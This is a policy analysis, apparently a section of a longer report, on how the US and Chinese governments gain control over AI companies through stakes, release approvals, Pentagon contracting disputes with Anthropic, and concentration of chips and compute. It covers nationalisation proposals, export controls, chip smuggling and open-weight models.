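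Three days later, aboard Air Force One, Trump confirmed that his officials were considering stakes in AI companies. He said that the public could become "a partner with the companies" (SiliconANGLE, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026) and that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. Unlike Sanders, Trump wanted the companies to agree to the stakes. Sacks, who had left his post by then, attacked the Sanders bill for speeding up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. He also warned of a central government AI with power over information and decisions, according to Fortune (2026).

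On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. The stake would have been worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). The talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

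Less than a week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. The delay may explain the urgency of the talks, but not the idea itself, which Altman had raised more than a year before. A speaker in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that OpenAI was short of money and wanted the kind of help Intel had received. After the government became a shareholder in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook and asked them to consider Intel for their chips. OpenAI would receive no cash for giving the government shares, so on this view it would benefit later, because the government would have a reason to help it.

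A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic has supported other ways of sharing the gains from AI. One of its papers recommends investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, lists equity-sharing among the possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. He has also suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). A general tax would take money from the companies without giving the government a special interest in any one of them.

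In late July the stake was still only a reported proposal. Kalash (2026) argued in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that giving up a small share could cost a company less than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up. By rough arithmetic, giving away 5 per cent of a company to avoid losing 50 per cent is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least about ten percentage points. Sanders's bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, so fear of that bill alone would not justify giving up the stake. Delayed releases and new regulations were more likely threats.

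Kalash also thinks the arrangement is dangerous, because a government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to investigate it. He proposes that an independent fund hold the shares without voting rights, and that the company receive no protection from competition or liability law. But these safeguards would remove much of what OpenAI hoped to gain, so it would have less reason to offer the government shares.

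The offered stake would have given officials a financial reason to use their power over OpenAI gently. It would not have brought the company's models under state control, and the government had already persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model without owning any of the company. Companies have good reasons to seek gentler treatment, but benefiting from it is different from profiting from state control.

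### State data and commercial software in China

The best evidence that working for the state can make an AI company more productive comes from a study of Chinese facial-recognition companies, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. These companies train their software on large numbers of face images, and the police have far more of them than any private firm could collect. A company that wins a police contract may get to train on this data. It can then use what its software has learned in products for shops, banks or apartment buildings, because data can be reused.

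The economists matched government procurement contracts with official registrations of new software to separate products for the government from products for commercial customers. They compared companies before and after their first police contract, and compared contracts in places with many surveillance cameras, where the police had more data, with contracts in places with few. Comparing only companies with and without contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose the best companies, and a contract brings money and prestige as well as data. Companies with access to more data went on to produce more software for both the government and commercial customers.

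*AI-tocracy* (2023), a related paper by the same economists and Andrew Kao, reports that companies that won a government contract for facial recognition produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after it than in the two years before. That figure includes the effects of everything a contract brings, including money, and perhaps some growth that would have happened anyway, so the effect of the data alone is probably smaller.

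American laboratories may gain less from close ties to the state than Chinese facial recognition companies did. Facial recognition depended on data that the state owned, while companies trained their chatbots largely on text from the internet. The closest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to train AI on the federal government's scientific data with the help of private companies. China is also a rising power, so its example shows that companies can profit from close ties to a state that is not trying to stop a decline.

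### Where commercial and security interests part

None of this shows that company leaders are insincere about China. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race narrative have legitimate worries. Anthropic, for example, gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, and in April 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find security flaws.

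Closer ties to the state can go against a company's interests, as they do for Nvidia. It earned $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and kept 56 per cent of that as profit, about five times the average margin of large American companies. Sales to China could add to this, and Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. Like Nvidia, Anthropic appeals to American leadership, but it does so to argue for restricting chip sales. Each company recommends the policy that suits its own business, so officials cannot judge which policy would work from the appeal to leadership alone.

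Gertz and Kilcrease conclude that commercial and security interests agree in some markets and conflict in others. They expect large businesses to be the most profitable customers for AI, and these cautious buyers may want the same reliable, secure systems as the government. Consumers have less reason to care whether a chatbot could help someone else attack a power grid. Companies that keep powerful models for their own use would face even less outside scrutiny. Safety also costs money. By one estimate they cite, safeguards take up 5 to 16 per cent of the computing power used to run leading models, so a company may cut them if its competitors do.

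Selling chips abroad creates a conflict within security policy. Chip companies want to sell everywhere, and those sales could help other countries build competitors to American AI. But if Washington keeps too many chips at home, those countries may buy from China instead, as many did with Huawei's 5G mobile networks. Gertz and Kilcrease favour selling to countries other than China if they meet American security standards, which would bring companies more sales but also more rules.

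They also warn that sheltering one company from its rivals may leave a government with less control over AI than it had when several companies were competing. If a single laboratory became much better than the rest, the government might find it easier to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. But so much of the economy would depend on that laboratory that it could resist rules it disliked.

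## How much control do governments now have over AI companies?

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for the government without giving it any shares, so ownership is a poor measure of control. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in the American University in Cairo's policy journal, the Cairo Review, describes four stages of control. A government first finds out what companies are building (visibility). It can then decide whether, when and to whom they release a model (permission), and use the models in its own secret work with priority over other customers (integration). Finally, it can take shares in a company or seize it (ownership).

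| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reporting rules from 2023 to 2025, voluntary testing since | Security reviews and model evaluations |
| Permission | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models and limited release of GPT-5.6, both in June 2026 | Registration of models before public release |
| Integration | Pentagon contracts, models in classified systems | State purchasing, state-funded computing centres |
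| Ownership | 9.9 per cent of Intel | Small stakes in some technology companies |

A later stage does not always bring more control. When the American government took a stake in Intel, it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. An export order can take a product off the market in a day, even if the government owns no shares in the company.

### From reporting rules to release decisions

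Biden's 2023 order made companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, share the results of their safety tests, and report large clusters of chips. It relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law passed during the Korean War to let presidents direct industry towards defence. Companies did not need permission to release a model. American control shrank when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though it later grew. After the revocation, companies could still submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department.

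On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and then to design a framework that lets companies ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify. Companies that take part give officials access to the model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days.

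The order does not require companies to get a licence. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Trump could not lawfully have required one because he lacked the necessary authority from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

Export law already gave officials authority over foreign users of AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using the company's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew both. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States, and Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute in New York, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would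 regulate AI.

Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though they gave no evidence or details. The Cairo Review cites press reports that Amazon's cloud division had alerted them. Amazon hosts Claude and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but it also sells its own AI models, so it may have helped trigger a ban in which it had several commercial interests. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

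On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI had not planned this limit and paused the release at the White House's request. There is no sign that any law required OpenAI to agree. But Anthropic's best models had by then been off the market for two weeks, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

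The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes the result as licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In some ways companies are worse off than under a licensing agency, which would normally publish its criteria, set deadlines and hear appeals. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to every major model, according to The Cairo Review. The government has a lot of power over any one release, but companies cannot predict how it will use that power.

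### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and mount cyberattacks, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or switch the model off.

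In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not written the surveillance laws with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the label implies that the company is a danger to national security and using the DPA would imply that it is essential.

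Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so the ban, if applied literally, would have threatened the company's survival.

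Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The main justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, had written the day before, after Hegseth had announced the result. In it, Michael described Anthropic as hostile and the threat as unacceptable. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She decided that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under the law at issue in her case, which defines one as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and that Hegseth had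 no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as the Washington Examiner reports in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, a ruling that the news site Bot Mutiny explains in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the buyer needs, and the majority held that motive does not matter. Anthropic's lack of an off switch did not help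 its case either, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic trains each one.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deception and subversion, not a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The courts were applying different laws, so their rulings could differ without contradicting each other, but they also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, whereas Lin thought it was retaliating for criticism. Anthropic's refusal clearly started the conflict, but Lin's explanation fits the later events better, because the government announced its decision before writing down its reasons and then sought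 the company's help. According to press reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos that spring. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

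On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree, because they have reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

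Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Its sales grew enormously anyway, and it kept its red lines. The government could stop buying from Anthropic, but it did not get Claude on the terms it wanted.

### Why China steers its companies

The Chinese government could take over an AI company much more easily than the American government could. The Cairo Review argues that China has little need to, because it can already influence companies in other ways. Officials can review a company's security, restrict its data, refuse to register its models or give it informal instructions, as they did over Nvidia's H200 chips. State-owned firms are important customers, and the state decides who can use the computing centres it pays for. The state can also gain influence through a small shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought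 1 per cent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board.

The Chinese government tries to build computing centres, standards and large orders around AI companies that remain formally private, an approach the article calls "steering before seizure". It does this because the laboratories need talented engineers, foreign research contacts and the freedom to try things quickly, and a takeover could drive away the people who make them useful. A nationalised laboratory might fall behind even if the state gave it more chips.

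That could change if, for example, a vital laboratory defied officials on a military or security matter, or China went to war over Taiwan. An American breakthrough might have the same effect if Beijing thought private companies were not serving the state's aims. Even then, the article predicts tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any seizure.

CFR sees the Communist Party's firm control as an advantage for China, because companies and officials know what is expected of them. The Cairo Review is less sure, because too much steering could stifle the companies. It also finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are as involved in military work as OpenAI and Anthropic are. The Chinese army uses DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download these without the company's help. China therefore seems to have firmer control over what its companies release, while American laboratories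 seem to work more closely with their country's armed forces.

### Should the state own the laboratories?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the American government to go much further and nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose that national laboratories develop the models and public utilities run the data centres, much as they supply water and electricity. Congress would supervise the laboratories, which would take no money from advertisers. The laboratories would train fewer models because they would not have to outdo each other. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

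Investors have not given up on Anthropic, whose shares sold well when it went public three months after the article appeared. They are more likely to give up on OpenAI, which is making heavy losses. But even if the government could buy a failed laboratory cheaply, running it would be expensive. Schneier and Sanders put the federal government's whole research budget at $200 billion, and Anthropic alone has committed to spending more than four times that over several years. They also want to bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. Their plan makes sense for a country willing to accept slower progress, but a government trying to stay ahead of China probably would not be.

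The journalist Spencer Ackerman proposed a more hostile takeover in November 2025, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He wants to use the industry leaders' claim that AI is vital to national security against them. If their companies ask for a bailout, he argues, the president should use the DPA to set contract prices so low that they almost amount to confiscation. Ackerman admits that the law is against him, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952 and Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse a year later. He hopes creative lawyers and new judges would get around this.

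Three months later Hegseth threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is a serious problem for Ackerman's proposal, because any power that lets one president take AI away from billionaires would also let another remove its safeguards.

Socialists disagree about whether to nationalize AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (July 2026) argued for going beyond Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' shares. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that the purpose of AI is to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a change of owner would not alter this.

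Adam Thierer opposes every version of government control, including minority stakes, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that officials would choose which companies and technical methods to support, and that companies would then compete for political favour. He also points out that the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago, and he doubts that newcomers could break through if each had to satisfy a regulator first. He would rather have broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg also expects government stakes to lead to cronyism, according to Fortune (2026), though officials can favour some companies without owning shares in them.

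The blogger jhallard, who once worked on the technical side of a leading AI laboratory, has a more practical objection. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without its objections to military work. In this scenario, employees work less hard, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors become nervous, so the company needs government loans, which come with more supervision. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

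There is some evidence that AI workers oppose government coercion of AI companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in its case against the Pentagon. There is less evidence that coercion drives investors away, since the dispute did not do so. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so nobody knows how its staff would have reacted to that.

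### The forecast of soft nationalisation

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would bring the leading laboratories together in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Other AI safety researchers thought this unlikely because the industry was too large, too valuable and too closely tied to the rest of the economy. They predicted soft nationalisation instead, in which the government would gradually gain control as its security worries grew and take over companies only as a last resort.

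Their forecast has been the more accurate one so far. Washington has not taken over any laboratory, and several measures on their list have appeared, including government access to unreleased models and government approval of customers. But they expected control to increase as AI became more dangerous, yet Trump abolished the reporting rules in 2025 while models were improving quickly. They also expected Washington to avoid holding back American AI, but it took Anthropic's two best models off the market. Their list ranged from ordinary contracts to full ownership, so almost any government action would have matched something on it.

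According to the Cairo Review, four things could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos is arguably already such a model. Military dependence may also have begun, since CFR notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when the Pentagon labelled it a risk.

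### Did the companies want this?

Companies wanted the government as a customer, and they accepted some scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered their models for testing, and Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access. Anthropic also kept Mythos from the public, conceding that some models are too dangerous for an ordinary release. This made it easier for officials to argue that release decisions should not be left to companies.

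The US government imposed its control over releases on AI companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach and was shocked by the new vetting system. Some in the industry even wanted to return to regulation like Biden's, because written rules would at least have told them what to expect.

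OpenAI's leaders have been the most open to government ownership. Altman has offered the government a 5 per cent stake, and he has said he has long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Futurism reports that he added this did not seem very likely on the current path.

AI companies have profited from selling to the state while deciding for themselves what to build and release. When the state began to make those decisions, Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models and OpenAI had to delay a launch. This is mostly evidence against the claim that AI companies profit by bringing their capabilities under state control.

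## Does the concentration of computing power help states take control?

Pete Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic showed that an official can threaten an AI company through the firms that supply its compute. For such threats to work in general, a few companies must make or own the compute that AI developers need, the government must have power over those companies, and the developers must have no other source of compute.

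### From chip-making machines to AI models

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that print the smallest circuits on silicon, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, buys these machines and makes most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs most AI processors but owns no chip factories. Three companies make the fast memory these processors need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

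Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with the finished chips and rent out time on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, train models on it and sell access to the models. Google designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models, so it depends on fewer outside companies.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and compares these with 117 policy documents, mostly from national governments. It finds that the policies concentrate on familiar topics, such as language models and investment, and often leave out materials, packaging and networking equipment.

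### Why each layer has few companies

Fixed costs, which a company pays once no matter how much it sells, explain much of the concentration. Suppose a chip costs $1 billion to design and $3,000 a copy to make. For a company that sells a million copies, the design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip, for a total of $4,000. For a newcomer that sells 100,000, it adds $10,000, for a total of $13,000. Customers have little reason to pay the newcomer's higher price, so it may never sell enough to bring its costs down. Chip factories and EUV machines have much larger fixed costs, and the companies that run the factories and build the machines also improve with practice.

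In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect the market for AI models to tend towards a few large firms. They argue that training a model is expensive while answering one more question with it is cheap, and that the compute, data and skilled staff a company gathers for one model also help it build others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that customers find it costly to switch suppliers and that a firm active in several layers of the AI supply chain can favour its own products.

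Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that, although training the world's best model is very expensive, a rival can train an equally good one six months later for a fraction of the cost. They also think that user data matters less than it did, because laboratories now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with answers that software can check. But they deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. Computing power could therefore be concentrated even if the market for models is not, with few companies at the start of the supply chain and more at the end.

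### Measuring concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, then

index = 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in this example. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

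Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for many layers of the chain, using figures available in July 2026.

| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | one company, 57% | 4,174 |
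| Chip-design software | three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of AI models | one company, 19% | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI processors, but one company sells about 86 per cent of them, and that share alone implies an index of at least 7,400. Factories in Taiwan make 92 per cent of the most advanced chips.

The mineral rows count countries and the others count companies. Counting countries makes more sense for judging state control, because a government has most power over companies on its own territory. The development of frontier models scores only about 500 when counted by company, but its score by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Customers can therefore choose among many developers, but nearly all of them are subject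 to American or Chinese law.

The low score for the use of models is also doubtful, because it comes from OpenRouter, where users favour cheap Chinese models. By contrast, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

A high concentration score matters little unless the seller can hurt the buyer. If gallium makes up 0.01 per cent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price makes the chip less than 0.1 per cent more expensive. China's power therefore comes from its ability to refuse to sell gallium, as it did to the United States in 2024. That power could fade within years, because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none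 of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc plants could yield five times current gallium production.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

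Ranking countries by where the compute is located gives a similar order. Customs and production records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China's share is higher here partly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. By rough arithmetic, adding the middle estimate would raise Chinese companies' share of the world's compute to between 8 and 9 per cent.

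The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading American-owned laboratories used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million in the world. Much of the rest does other work, such as choosing advertisements and videos for Google's and Meta's users. A government that controlled every leading laboratory would still not control most AI compute. It could reach more of it through the five owners.

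One of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, shows the size of the gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, because computers cannot safely use more power than the building can cool. They estimated that four buildings could run up to 286 megawatts of equipment. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the three buildings that seemed to be operating held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

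An Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the whole Horinger site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when Colossus 2 will probably still be far ahead.

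### Detecting, counting and withholding compute

Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI because they can detect it, count it and keep it from people, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. In the Horinger study, an example of detection, two researchers outside China estimated the size of a Chinese site from photographs of its roofs. Chips are also physical objects that companies sell in known numbers, and two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at the same time. But anyone with a copy of a piece of software can make more almost for free, and nobody can reliably take back a model after its developer has published it.

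A large data centre also needs a lot of electricity. In the United States a new power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, according to Akimitsu, so officials who approve connections help decide who can build. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip shortages also give Washington more leverage, presumably because a buyer who loses one supplier cannot easily find another.

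Withholding chips is harder in practice. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Signs of smuggling sometimes appear in customs records. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in those two years, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

Some American policymakers want to check where chips are. One method would time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. But if no reply came, officials would not know where the chip had gone. Location checks also cannot catch a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the chips are where they should be. Even so, the smuggled chips amount to about 3 per cent of the world's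 compute by Epoch AI's middle estimate. The controls have limited China's access to compute but have not cut it off.

The United States does not control the whole chip supply chain either. It depends on the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling to China, and on Taiwan to keep making the chips. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that American chip-makers also depend on China for more than 5 per cent of their equipment and materials, and that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

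### Countries that rent from American or Chinese companies

Most countries own little AI compute and make none of the chips. The OECD expects them to benefit from using foreign AI but to receive few of the profits. They will also be exposed to price rises, interruptions, export controls and suppliers who keep the best models for favoured customers. Foreign users of Anthropic's best models experienced this in June 2026.

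Having a data centre on its territory only partly helps a state take control. Liu and Turobov distinguish between the country where a company has its headquarters and the country where the work happens. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves work in Switzerland. Companies based in Vietnam hold one position, but work for four takes place there. Liu and Turobov argue that neither connection alone shows that a government is in control. The host government can inspect a foreign company's data centre or cut off its electricity, while the company's home government can order it to stop serving customers there or selling them chips.

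Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies extracted a resource, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. The difference matters if a government wants to end the arrangement. Oil-producing states nationalised their oilfields and went on selling oil. A government that seized a data centre would own chips that became outdated within a few years, and would need the same foreign suppliers to replace them.

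Renting from a Chinese company would only replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, and Chinese hardware is hard to get. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not make enough for customers in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Chinese models are easier to obtain because many are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training and anyone can run a copy. A country that runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips it has already bought does not risk losing the model, but it could still lose access to the next generation of chips.

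### Cheaper AI, open models and Chinese chips

Falling costs weaken any control that works by limiting compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,300 today will cost $100 in a year and less than $8 in two years. The OECD's price index for language models fell more slowly, by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year, but it covers prices across the market rather than the cost of a fixed level of performance. On either estimate, a country that cannot afford a capability now may be able to afford it in a few years.

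But the leader's costs fall too. If a task becomes 13 times cheaper, the owner of most of the world's chips can do 13 times as much of it. The OECD also points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more computing per task than chatbots, so the total cost of using AI can rise while prices fall. Limits on compute are therefore better at restricting how much AI a rival can use than at keeping it from having a particular capability.

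Open-weight models are a greater problem for a government that wants to keep a capability secret or restricted. Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public, but it cannot control models that others publish. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from published fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than discovering unknown flaws, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome. Still, no government can now withdraw GLM 5.3 the way the US government withdrew Anthropic's models.

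Goldstein and Salib expect open-weight developers to stay close behind the leading companies indefinitely. That is less certain if those companies release fewer of their best models, because some open-weight developers rely on distilling them. Governments could slow these developers by preventing distillation, but that would not affect models already published.

Chinese chips are a weaker threat to American control. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could fall from about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

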